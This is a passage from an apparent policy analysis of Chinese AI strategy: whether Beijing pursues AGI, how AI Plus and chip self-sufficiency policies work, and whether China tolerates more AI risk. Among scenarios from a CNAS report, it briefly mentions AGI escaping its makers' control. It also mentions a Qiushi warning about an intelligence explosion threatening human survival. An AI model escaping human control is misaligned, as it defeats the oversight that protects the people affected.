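A passage in the 2017 plan that Jamestown does not quote is better evidence for its view. The plan calls for systems whose "learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels", which is close to a definition of AGI and does not depend on the ambiguous term. But the passage is about "blended" intelligence, meaning people and machines working together, so the machine alone may not have to reach the human level.

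The Politburo used the term in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, from the British research institute GovAI, notes that this was the first summary of a Politburo meeting to promote such systems. It translates the instruction as attaching importance to "general artificial intelligence", while the South China Morning Post translated the same phrase as "artificial general intelligence". The Chinese supports both versions, but the first reads as a response to a popular chatbot and the second as an endorsement of Silicon Valley's most ambitious project.

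Context sometimes shows which meaning is intended. At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry, MIIT, told its departments to plan for both "general large models and industry-specific large models", in Jamestown's translation. The word for "general" is again *tongyong*, and here it must mean "general-purpose", because the ministry contrasts it with "industry-specific". Jamestown nevertheless concludes from the meeting that AGI "had been written into the operating system of national industrial strategy".

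The clause in the 15th Five-Year Plan, 探索通用人工智能发展路径, is harder to interpret. The term 通用人工智能 could mean AGI, in which case the state has committed to looking for ways to build it, or general-purpose AI, in which case the state wants to work out how models with many uses should develop, an ordinary aim for an industrial plan. In the comments on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one reader argued for "general-purpose" and pointed out that the phrase had been in Chinese plans since 2017. After some discussion, the commenters concluded that the phrase is "genuinely ambiguous".

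The AGI reading is somewhat more likely. A government has little reason to "explore" paths to general-purpose models in 2026, when Alibaba and DeepSeek already offer them to anyone. The clause also resembles one in a 2023 policy from the city of Beijing, which called for "exploring new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. The national version directly follows a list that includes robots and swarms. However, "development path" could refer to business models and industrial standards.

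Readers also disagree about how strongly the clause commits the state. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A commenter on LessWrong argued that five-year plans, unlike the 2017 plan, usually affect the promotion of provincial leaders and so bring in public money. But promotions depend on results that superiors can measure, and the clause has no target, budget or date, and its verb, "explore", is about the mildest available. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had seven of the 28 smartest language models in one index.

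### The case that Beijing wants AGI

The Chinese state pays for research that is plainly about AGI, which supports Jamestown's argument better than its translations do. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with the backing of the city and two national ministries, in partnership with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of a human, which does not fit the general-purpose reading. In 2023 the Beijing city government planned to pool computing power from several clouds, fund research on large models and set up platforms for evaluating AGI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences added a centre for AGI software in 2024, and in April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme that divided AGI into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence.

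Jamestown concludes from these steps that an idea had moved from local trials to national policy. It published this argument in October 2025, five months before the national plan adopted language much like the city's, so its account of where policy was heading has held up fairly well. But its claim that AGI has become "central" to Beijing's strategy has not held up, since AGI gets only half a sentence in the 140-page plan.

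Hannas and Chang think Americans look for a Chinese AGI programme in the wrong place. Most American developers expect to reach AGI by training ever larger language models on ever more chips. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a second route, in which an AI system learns by acting in the world through a robot, drone or other body. They say that China is embracing this approach "both for commercial reasons and as a path" to AGI. A third route copies features of the brain. If they are right, the lack of giant Chinese data centres is weak evidence that China is not pursuing AGI, because some of its AGI research does not need them.

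The embodied route is based on the idea that AI learns poorly from text. A language model can learn from its training data that a glass breaks when it falls, but a robot can drop one, see what happens and correct its expectations. With enough robots, the system constantly collects new data and uses it to improve. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* calls this an "embodied closed-loop" and compares it with the American hope that AI will speed up its own development by doing AI research. American Affairs reports that Chinese supporters of embodied AI tend to think enlarging language models will not lead to AGI.

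Hannas cites Wuhan more than any other example. A presentation by CSET analysts describes a pilot project there that aims to "embody" AI in the city's industry, commerce and social life, then extend it to Hubei province and eventually the whole country. Hannas, who once ran the CIA's work on open sources about Chinese science, told The Washington Times (2025) that human-level AI will not come from larger models alone, that it will sooner or later need a body, and that China understands this.

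Hannas also estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the Chinese government's spending on AGI may go to alternatives to large language models. He based this on the number of funding items in government plans he collected for 2024 and 2025 because, he said, nobody knows the actual sums. The count is a weak guide to spending, since items can differ enormously in size. If a ministry funded four brain-inspired projects at 5 million yuan each and six large-model projects at 100 million each, the alternatives would make up 40 percent of the items but about 3 percent of the money.

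The estimate also leaves out spending by companies such as Alibaba. It depends on a judgment about which projects count as AGI research, and a grant for a robot hand could be included or left out. The figure is decent evidence that Chinese officials take several routes to AGI seriously, but it cannot show how much the state is spending on any of them.

A proposal by Zhu Songchun, BIGAI's director, is evidence that AGI was not yet a top national priority. According to *AI proposals at Two Sessions*, a post on LessWrong, he proposed to a national advisory body that China should raise AGI to the level of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced nuclear weapons, missiles and China's first satellite. Zhu probably would not have asked for this if the leadership had already agreed to it, though his institute would also benefit from the change.

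### The case that it mainly wants something else

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI." He thinks they see AI as a general-purpose technology that will make many industries more productive. He says Chinese companies are instead competing to build efficient models, get AI widely adopted and put it into physical products. He makes exceptions for a few companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose leaders do talk about AGI.

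Efficiency means getting more out of each chip. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each fragment of text, so a large model costs about as much to run as a much smaller one. Developers also store a model's parameters with less precision, and Alibaba's techniques for doing this can halve the memory a model needs. Chan's examples of adoption include foreign users such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. His examples of physical products include self-driving taxis, a ByteDance phone with an assistant that operates other apps, and the more than 5,000 humanoid robots that Unitree built in 2025.

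These are good descriptions of what the companies do, but some are better evidence than others of what the state wants. A laboratory short of chips would try to use them efficiently whether it was building AGI or a shopping assistant. Adoption is better evidence because the government chose to promote it through AI Plus.

Chan treats robotics as a race that China is running instead of the race to AGI, while Hannas and Chang see the same kind of machine as a way of getting there. The five-year plan's support for embodied AI fits both readings. Factories need robots that repeat a few movements cheaply and predictably, whereas researchers who hope to reach AGI want robots that learn unfamiliar tasks and share what they have learned with other machines. Subsidies for assembly lines therefore support Chan's reading. Public money for robots with no foreseeable customer would support Hannas and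 Chang's, and BIGAI's research may be an example.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke go further than Chan and call the story of a race to AGI between the two countries "powerful, yet misleading". They wrote in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and saw current methods as promising but probably not enough to reach it. They also wrote that the top leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target, and that there were "no signs" of a large state project like the Manhattan Project. In their view, the real race is between American companies. The clause in the 2026 plan weakens their point about priorities a little, since AGI may now be a national aim of some kind, but it doesn't show state spending on the scale they were looking for.

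An unnamed expert from a leading Chinese university gave a similar account at a December 2025 meeting in Tokyo that Kulacki helped to organise. The expert said that large Chinese companies were pursuing AGI and there was some wider interest in it, but it was not driving Party policy or the decisions of most investors and local governments. A Chinese academic has reasons to sound reassuring in front of American, Japanese and Korean colleagues, but the account is consistent with the budgets and programmes that outsiders can see.

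The distribution of compute is harder to misrepresent to foreign audiences. A government that wanted to reach AGI quickly by the American route, with far fewer chips than its rival, would gather those chips in one or two places. China's chips are spread among dozens of developers, state-linked clouds and provincial data centres, and the developers compete with one another for more. Hannas and Chang can reply that embodied and brain-inspired research needs less compute. Jamestown replies that the state does not need a single laboratory, because under what the Party calls the "new national system" it can direct many institutes and companies at once. Nobody outside China can rule this out, but it would be odd for a state directing these companies to have dozens of them duplicate each other's training runs.

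In his testimony, Chan denies that Beijing is aiming at AGI, but he does describe a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make chips. The state supports makers of every important kind of chipmaking equipment, Huawei coordinates a network of factories, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced type of lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon. The Party-state treats chipmaking as urgent, and its support for AGI looks nothing like this effort.

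Beijing's chip programme is consistent with wanting AGI, but harder to reconcile with wanting it first. A leadership that hoped to build AGI with large models would start with chips if it saw that Washington controlled the supply. But a government trying to win a race to AGI in the next few years would also take every foreign chip it could get. Beijing limited its purchases of the H200, so it was willing to give up computing power now for a stronger chip industry later.

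### What being first would be worth

The dispute mixes three separate claims: that Beijing wants AGI, that it wants AGI before the United States has it, and that it expects a lasting advantage from being first. Jamestown's evidence about institutes and local programmes is relevant almost entirely to the first claim. A country can fund research on a technology for decades without expecting a lasting advantage from being the first to succeed.

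Much of the alarm in Washington depends on the belief that AI could give one country a lasting advantage. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, includes this belief among the ideas behind American strategy that "deserve closer examination". The most detailed treatment is Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for CNAS, a Washington think tank. Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers how it could change the balance between the two countries. It could speed up economic growth, give one side more influence over the world's information, provide new weapons, escape its makers' control, or upset politics at home. In each case the country would still have to put AGI to use at a low enough cost to justify choosing it over the alternatives, and Stokes thinks it could sometimes fail to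 do so.

The report recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. If that is feasible, it would shorten a Chinese lead, and China could presumably shorten an American lead the same way. Chinese developers already train models on the answers of American ones. China's leaders have spent years catching up in this way, so they might reasonably doubt that being first to AGI would give anyone a permanent advantage. They may also think of AI as something like electricity, which American Affairs calls perhaps the most influential view of AI in China. On that view, a country gains most by using the technology well, whoever invents it.

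Stokes considers four interpretations of the evidence on whether China is pursuing AGI at all, and concludes that the answer is probably "a messy and still-developing mix" of them. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, he writes, but it is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI that it is for Silicon Valley, and it may never become one. The documents largely support this view. China's goals of leadership in the field, self-sufficiency and diffusion are explicit and sincere. Its interest in AGI is real but modest by comparison. None of the documents supports the claim that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first to gain a lasting advantage, and the limits on imported chips are evidence against it.

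### What would show a change of aim

A State Council document that defined the Chinese term as human-level AI and set a deadline for achieving it would settle the argument about translation. A central budget for AGI would be stronger evidence than any speech, if it funded work with no obvious commercial use. Either would show that Beijing wanted AGI, but not that it was racing to be first.

The best evidence that Beijing expects to win by being first would be a decision to concentrate scarce chips in one or two laboratories, or to drop its limits on foreign chips while they were still for sale. An order to stop publishing the weights of the best models would also suggest this, because a country with that expectation would not want to hand its work to its rivals. But the order could have other motives, such as fear of misuse, and China gives up little by releasing weights freely as long as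 its models are behind. An analyst would need to see the order together with one of the other signs.

Most of the change since the middle of 2026 has been in rhetoric. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory magazine, published a warning about an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might come to threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*, LessWrong). The Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, is loose enough that some Chinese readers take it to mean only a burst of progress. If the leadership does believe in an intelligence explosion, it has a stronger reason both to want AGI first and to fear it. The *Qiushi* article does not set a goal for China, either to reach AGI first or to hold back.

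Company leaders have been more direct. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but have not accepted the idea of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If so, the industry's view has changed, but the state has not obviously followed. In September, VandeHei still found Chinese officials preoccupied with adoption and control.

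The American rule of 19 November on overseas data centres may force Beijing to show its priorities. With less foreign computing power available, the government will have to decide whether to let companies, hospitals and ministries compete for domestic chips or to reserve a large share for whoever seems closest to AGI. At the start of December, Tencent, Z.ai and Moonshot all faced delays to their next models, so there was no sign yet that the government had given any one developer priority.

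## Whether China follows a long-term AI plan

China's leaders have wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017, but that alone doesn't mean they have a strategy for doing so. In the strict sense, a government follows a long-term strategy if it keeps the same goals for many years, chooses policies because it expects them to serve those goals, and continues those policies when they become expensive. The third condition is the most informative, because almost any government will pursue a goal while doing so is cheap and popular.

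The 2017 plan sets targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, but these don't by themselves show that China has a strategy, because officials can publish targets without deciding what they would give up to meet them. A pattern that analysts notice only afterwards may not reflect a strategy either. If a hundred cities back a hundred industries and three of the industries succeed, a historian who studies only those three will find early subsidies and supportive speeches, and may conclude that Beijing picked the winners. To show that a success was planned, an analyst needs evidence from before the success that officials chose the policy for the reason now given.

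### From a State Council document to a factory

Beijing carries out its AI policy through a chain of plans, instructions and money that runs from the State Council to individual companies. AI Plus is the best current example.

The AI Plus programme was little more than a slogan when China's leadership announced it at an economic conference in 2024. In July 2025, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) still called it a "policy meme", a rallying cry that gave no ministry a specific task. A month later, the State Council sent every province and ministry its opinions on AI Plus, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It set adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 and put the planning agency, the NDRC, in charge of coordination. It did not specify how much money would be spent, and it told each region to adapt the programme to local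 conditions.

Ministries then write plans for their own sectors. In manufacturing, they intend to select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", according to CSET's translation of the plan, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. They also want factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models, and developers to build specialised models for every branch of industry. Energy has its own plan, the National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), and so do schools, in CSET's *"AI + Education" Action Plan*. In both, officials promise results among the best in the world, a standard that is hard to check.

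Provinces and cities carry out most of the practical work. The north-eastern industrial province of Liaoning responded to AI Plus by setting a goal of a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027, centred on the cities of Shenyang and Dalian. *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), from the American think tank FPRI, lists the usual local incentives: subsidies for using AI models, benefits for skilled recruits, and compute vouchers, which companies can spend on rented processing power. Local governments also host pilot bases, where companies test AI applications and turn the successful ones into standards for others. By December 2026 China had more than 30 national bases, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). At one in Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building a test centre for AI in the software that factories use for design, production and management,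 with 20 demonstration projects planned.

Much of the money comes through government guidance funds. A government puts in the first part of the capital and sets the priorities, while professional managers bring in other investors and choose the companies. Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes a three-tier national fund from 2025. The central fund invests in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds, usually run by private venture capitalists, that buy shares in start-ups. The central fund has 100 billion yuan, about $14 billion. The government hopes it will attract a trillion yuan over its lifetime, which is probably where Kyle Chan got the $138 billion he gave Congress as the fund's size.

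The state also makes computing power cheaper. Luong reports in "Two Loops" that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half. Yu describes planners siting new wind, solar, nuclear and coal plants alongside clusters of data centres.

Companies respond to funding and government signals. In November 2023 the industry ministry, MIIT, named humanoid robots as a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities then wrote plans and set up funds for robots. Unitree, until then a fairly obscure firm, quickly raised nearly a billion yuan from state and private investors. Within two years, China had more than 150 makers of humanoid robots.

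Finally, Beijing revises the policy. The NDRC has made it harder to get approval for new data centres and has told local governments to avoid duplicating investments. In January 2025 the State Council told provinces to consolidate their guidance funds. Beijing also extends programmes it likes. The government's 2026 work report added the aim of an "intelligent economy", according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reported that in November the NDRC promised to deepen AI Plus through 2030.

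DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) find in the RAND study *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* that coordination is strongest when Beijing sets an agenda and mobilises people behind it, and weaker during implementation.

### What the 70 percent counts

The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The devices include internet-connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables, and the agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user. The rate is not the share of companies or people using AI.

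The opinions do not define what the rate is a percentage of. It could be the share of households that own such a device, the share of devices sold, or something else. If phones count, and manufacturers put an AI assistant into every new model, China could pass 70 percent just because people replace their old phones, even if no factory changes how it works.

The progress figures from 2026 don't show whether China has beaten its 2027 target, because that target is about devices and agents. On 1 December, Xinhua cited NDRC data that put the penetration of AI in "key industries" above 80 percent. "Penetration" could mean that most companies in an industry depend on AI in production, or only that most have tried it somewhere. Microsoft estimated that 16.3 percent of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3 percent in the United States, although Luong notes that Microsoft's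 coverage of China was less robust.

AI use in China is growing fast. Models on the country's public clouds processed 537 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024. But the target is so loose that officials will probably be able to announce in 2027 that they have met it. AI Plus is also popular with the ministries, mayors and companies that benefit from it, so it has hardly tested the leadership's persistence yet.

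### Chips as a harder test

Self-sufficiency in chips is a better test of long-term planning because progress has been slow and expensive. China's two largest contract chipmakers, Hua Hong and SMIC, date from the 1990s and 2000. In 2014 the government set a goal of leading the world in every major segment of the industry by 2030, and created a national investment fund, known as the Big Fund, to pursue it. DiPippo and colleagues put the fund's first round at 139 billion yuan, its second in 2019 at 200 billion and its third in 2024 at 344 billion. The government launched the third round, the largest so far, even though investigators had accused senior managers in 2022 of steering billions to favoured firms and embezzling state money.

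The domestic share of China's AI chip market reached nearly 41 percent in 2025, and Chan attributes about half of those sales to Huawei. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had 90 percent or more of the market. But a rising share can exaggerate the growth of Chinese production. Suppose Chinese makers sell 40,000 chips in a year and foreign makers sell 360,000, giving Chinese makers a 10 percent share. If American export controls and Beijing's own import limits cut foreign sales to 60,000, the Chinese share rises to 40 percent even though Chinese sales haven't changed. Chinese companies do plan to make many more chips. Huawei expects to produce 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon plans to produce 500,000.

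Chip manufacturing is the bottleneck. Export restrictions keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so its factories print the finest patterns in several passes on older ones. Each pass can introduce errors, so more chips are faulty and the good ones cost more. SMIC, Hua Hong and factories linked to Huawei still aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a year to 100,000 within one to two years. Chan thinks the Shenzhen prototype of the more advanced type of machine is probably years from commercial use. At this rate, the 2014 goal of world leadership by 2030 looks out of reach.

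The government has responded by committing itself further. The "extraordinary measures" in the 15th Five-Year Plan are meant to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. They therefore address a broad dependence on foreign technology, beyond the US export controls that Chan emphasized. The state also guarantees some demand for domestic products. A 2025 rule gives them a 20 percent price advantage when government buyers compare bids, and Yu describes purchasing mandates that give domestic AI chips a minimum market.

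This record comes close to meeting the strict definition of a strategy. The goal has been stable since at least 2014, before the American sanctions, and Beijing has spent more after scandals and accepted slower progress in AI models by limiting imports of Nvidia's chips. But Chan thinks the American restrictions greatly accelerated the programme. Before then, Chinese AI developers bought nearly all their chips from Nvidia, and the state let them. Much of Beijing's willingness to spend more and accept slower progress developed only after the sanctions began.

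### Waste, copying and missed targets

In July 2025 Xi complained that officials kept proposing the same projects in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be doing so?" he asked, in the translation by DiPippo and colleagues. Provinces duplicate each other's projects because local guidance funds usually have to invest in their own area, even if the best companies are elsewhere. Officials also change posts every three to five years, so they need projects that produce visible results before they leave.

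By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, called the rush a significant waste of resources, especially computing power. Despite the "East Data, West Computing" plan to locate data centres in the west, many of the more than 500 projects that developers proposed in 2023 and 2024 were outside the western provinces. Leia Wang reports that many data centres have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. China was short of advanced chips throughout this period, so the idle capacity does not look like the result of careful central planning.

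The funds have missed their targets too. In a study of 1,849 guidance funds that DiPippo and colleagues cite, only 26 percent had reached their intended size by 2021, and only about a third had made any investment. By the end of 2024, according to Leia Wang, the funds had 6.4 trillion yuan in commitments against a goal of 10.4 trillion. Investors are also less patient than the government intends. National funds nominally wait 15 to 20 years for a return, but more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a redemption clause, which makes the investment much like a loan by forcing a company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target.

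Leia Wang argues that the waste is still useful to Beijing. When too many companies make the same product, prices fall and more people use it. Competition among language models cut the price of access by more than 90 percent. Electric cars had gone through something similar. State support helped create about 500 ventures, some 400 of them closed, and the survivors' cars were cheap enough to compete anywhere. In 2025 BYD overtook Tesla as the world's largest seller of battery-electric cars.

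This explains how waste can be useful, but it isn't evidence that anyone planned it. The Politburo has launched a campaign against "involution", competition so intense that nobody gains from it, which it would be unlikely to do if overcapacity were its strategy. Wang says the campaign has had no meaningful results so far and that many observers doubt the state will enforce it seriously. The leaders may be tolerating an accident that turned out to help them. Successful industries get most of the attention, but the system that includes BYD also includes Wuhan Hongxin, a chipmaker that received large investments under political pressure and then collapsed.

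### The case for continuity

The best-known argument for a Chinese long-term plan is Rush Doshi's book *The Long Game* (2021), which covers China's foreign policy as a whole. Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argues from Party texts and Chinese conduct that Beijing has sought to displace the United States since the end of the Cold War. In Doshi's account, Beijing first tried to weaken American influence in Asia, began building its own there after the 2008 financial crisis, and has extended both efforts to the rest of the world since about 2016. He argues that Chinese leaders changed their methods when their view of American strength changed.

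If Doshi is right, a change of tactics is not evidence against a long-term plan, because adapting is part of the plan. That makes the theory hard to test, since a supporter can explain both a loosening and a tightening of AI policy as adjustments to circumstances. Doshi's historical account gives some reason to expect a strategy for AI, but evidence that one exists has to come from AI policy itself.

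DiPippo and colleagues write that every generation of Chinese leaders since the late Qing dynasty, which fell in 1912, has wanted to restore national strength by matching and then surpassing the leading industrial powers. This is probably true, but it is little help in predicting policy, because Mao's backyard steel furnaces and Deng's welcome to foreign investors both served that goal. The ranking of goals has also changed under a single leader. The researchers counted policy phrases in Chinese academic journals, which tend to follow official priorities, and found that self-reliance and technology leadership gained the most ground between 2015 and 2025, while employment and global competitiveness stagnated or lost ground.

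*Full Stack*, RAND's earlier study of AI industrial policy (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), connects Beijing's policies to its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. It describes state support at every level of the industry, from chips to applications, and predicts that this support will speed up China's progress despite some waste and conflicting priorities. The breadth of the support is good evidence that the state takes the goal seriously, but weaker evidence of a strategy, because subsidising every level of the industry avoids some of the choices a strategy requires.

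Luong makes the most detailed case for continuity in AI. The "two loops" of the title are cycles in which using AI improves it. In the digital loop, Chinese developers publish open-weight models, other developers adapt them, and the original developers learn from the adaptations. In the physical loop, factories and robots that use AI produce data for training better models, which factories then use. At one factory in Guangdong, AI trained on camera images improved quality inspection, reduced equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved more than a million yuan a year.

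Luong traces the policies behind both loops through official documents. The 2017 plan encouraged open-source platforms and the spread of AI through industry, and later plans repeated both aims. Xi called data a new factor of production in 2017, the Party leadership formally adopted the idea in 2020, and the government set up a National Data Administration in 2023. These dates come before the success of DeepSeek and Qwen, so officials did not simply invent the policy afterwards to explain that success.

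The documents do not show that anyone foresaw how the parts would fit together. In 2017 "open source" mostly meant software tools, and Chinese companies were copying Meta and Google. Open models began to outnumber closed ones in China only in 2023, when developers who lacked chips and foreign customers had their own reasons to give models away. Luong leaves open whether the approach is "genuine strategic preference or adaptation to necessity". The physical loop is also less complete than it appears in the diagram. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in the People's Daily in April 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered" and had become a leading obstacle to better models. Factories may be producing data that does not reach the developers who need it.

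### Four eras since 2017

Singer and Sheehan see Chinese AI policy as less orderly. They divide it into four eras since 2017 and argue that it swings between growth and control. In their account, leaders help companies when they feel technologically behind and the economy is weak, and restrain companies when they feel strong.

| Era | Conditions | Policy | Main agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Growth around 6.5%; leaders see China as catching up | Heavy investment, little regulation | Science ministry (MOST) |
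| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021; high confidence in Chinese AI | Fines, investigations, rules for algorithms | Internet regulator (CAC) |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; shock of ChatGPT | Looser rules, more help for industry | CAC and NDRC |
| "Crossroads", since early 2025 | Weak economy; confidence restored by DeepSeek | Mixed | Undecided |

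The crackdown is the hardest part of this history to reconcile with a single-minded AI plan. Alibaba was one of the companies the state relied on to develop AI, yet regulators stopped the share offering of its financial affiliate, Ant Group, at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. They also investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. Investors had counted on such listings to get their money back.

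Singer and Sheehan explain that many in the Party thought China had largely caught up in AI. Its companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, so strict regulation seemed to carry little risk. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that they had been wrong about the technology that mattered most. Protests against pandemic lockdowns broke out the same month, and by June 2023 youth unemployment had reached 21.3 percent. The state made economic growth a priority again, and the CAC softened its draft rules for generative AI.

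The theory fits the events, but there have been only three turning points, and several things changed at each one. Confidence seems to explain more than the economy does. Policy was permissive in 2017, when growth was healthy, and the crackdown began in 2020, when growth was lower than in 2022. But if confidence were enough to cause a crackdown, DeepSeek's success should have led to another one. Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of one in July 2025, including reports that some DeepSeek employees had surrendered their passports, but the State Council published its AI Plus targets the following month. In late 2026 the NDRC promised both to deepen AI Plus and to strengthen AI regulation, so policy had not clearly swung either way.

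### Changing tactics or no plan

The eras differ mainly in how the state treated private companies and which agency was in charge. The industrial programmes continued through all of them, so in these areas the eras look like changes of tactics. In 2021, in the middle of the crackdown, the leadership made technological self-reliance the top economic goal of its five-year plan. A year later it launched "East Data, West Computing". The Big Fund raised money in both the "Go-Go" and "Catch-Up" eras.

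But the crackdown also hurt the companies and investors China needed to lead in AI. Together with the withdrawal of foreign investors and stricter financial rules, it helped push venture fundraising in 2024 to its lowest level in almost a decade. State investors had to step in, supplying 82 percent of new commitments to venture funds that year. A leadership that put AI first would have been more careful with those companies and investors. Singer and Sheehan's account suggests that leaders underestimated the damage, which would make the crackdown a mistake rather than a change of goal. Even so, the leaders were willing to take the risk to keep political control, so they probably rank leading in AI below control when the two conflict.

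The eras therefore rule out a fixed programme that Beijing has carried out step by step since 2017, but not a looser strategy with lasting goals and improvised means. The evidence for such a strategy is strong for chips and weaker for the spread of AI through the economy. For open-weight models, the evidence is consistent with a policy that Beijing embraced more fully once the policy was working.

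How long the strategy lasts may depend on money. China's overall budget deficit reached 9 percent of GDP in 2025, and local governments have lost much of their income from land sales. DiPippo and colleagues find that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government purchases have levelled off or fallen since about 2022. Yet the US Chamber of Commerce, in its preface to Rhodium Group's *The Next Generation of Chinese Industrial Policy* (2026), describes Beijing as "doubling down" under pressure. Both can be right because the state increasingly shifts the cost to banks and companies through directed lending and rules on what they must buy. This works better for chips, where the central government has its own funds and can still borrow, than for AI Plus. Provinces and cities, which have the least money to spare of any part of the state, provide many of that programme's subsidies and vouchers.

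## The argument that China accepts more AI risk

A government can pursue leadership in AI for decades and still use the technology carefully. The second major claim about Beijing is that it knowingly accepts dangers from AI that Western governments and companies would refuse. Most versions concern deployment risk, the harm that can come from putting an AI system into use or releasing it to others. Some also concern development risk, the harm that can come from building a more capable model.

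### When an actor decides to deploy

Risk tolerance is how much expected harm an actor knowingly accepts for a given benefit. In a simple model, an actor deploys a system if

benefit > w × p × h

Here p is the chance of harm as the actor sees it, h is the size of the harm, and w is the weight the actor gives to harm. An actor with a w of 1 treats a unit of harm as cancelling a unit of benefit. An actor with a lower w is more tolerant of risk.

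Suppose a hospital expects a benefit of 100 from an AI system that reads scans, and a serious failure would do harm of 1,000. Let w be the weight the managers give to expected harm relative to benefit. If they put the chance of failure at 5 percent, the expected harm is 50, and they will use the system if w is below 2. If they put it at 15 percent, the expected harm is 150, and they will use the system only if w is below about 0.67. An outsider who sees the system running can't tell whether the managers give harm little weight or think failure is unlikely.

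Conduct can even mislead observers about which managers give more weight to harm. Managers with a w of 1.5 who believe the 5 percent figure will deploy, because 1.5 × 50 is only 75, while managers with a w of 0.8 who believe the 15 percent figure will refuse, because 0.8 × 150 is 120. The second hospital looks more cautious, although its managers give harm about half as much weight.

Analysts who say that China tolerates more risk may therefore be describing Chinese officials or developers who underestimate the harm. Better information would correct that mistake, but it would not change the minds of people who knew the odds and accepted them.

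Enforcement may also be weak, allowing companies to take risks that the government has refused. A company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage its product does will treat h as 100 instead of 1,000. Even at a 15 percent chance of failure, it will deploy the product if w is below about 6.7, so a cautious company would go ahead.

Or governments may weigh harms differently. A chatbot might have a benefit of 100, an expected harm of 50 from bad medical advice and an expected harm of 10 from political content. A government that gives both harms a weight of 1 will allow it, because the total harm of 60 is less than the benefit. A government that gives medical harm the same weight but political harm a weight of 8 will ban it, because the total harm is then 130.

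Willingness to accept risk also varies among groups within China. National leaders worry about growth, the rivalry with the United States and anything that might turn people against the Party. Local officials may have moved to another post before a harm appears, and they have reasons to hide it if they are still there. Companies consider the fines, lost customers or trouble with regulators that a harm would bring. The public faces most of the physical danger but seldom decides whether to deploy an AI system.

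### Drexel and Kelley's argument

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, both then at the think tank CNAS, made the best-known case that China accepts more AI risk in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article. Their main concern is accidents. They point out that the superpowers worried about missiles during the Cold War, but the period's worst nuclear disaster happened at Chernobyl, a badly designed Soviet power station whose operators made mistakes. They think AI could go wrong in similarly mundane ways. Trading programs briefly wiped a trillion dollars off share prices in the 2010 "flash crash", and NotPetya, a 2017 Russian cyberattack on Ukraine, spread to computers across the world.

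The argument starts from public opinion. In an Ipsos survey published in 2022, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Drexel and Kelley trace this optimism partly to censorship. They write that when news of a derailment or a tainted drug spreads in the United States, people get angry and legislators tighten the rules, whereas Chinese officials suppress such news and falsify death tolls. They call the result "disaster amnesia," in which the public can't demand change, nothing forces the government to learn, and business owners take chances with safety.

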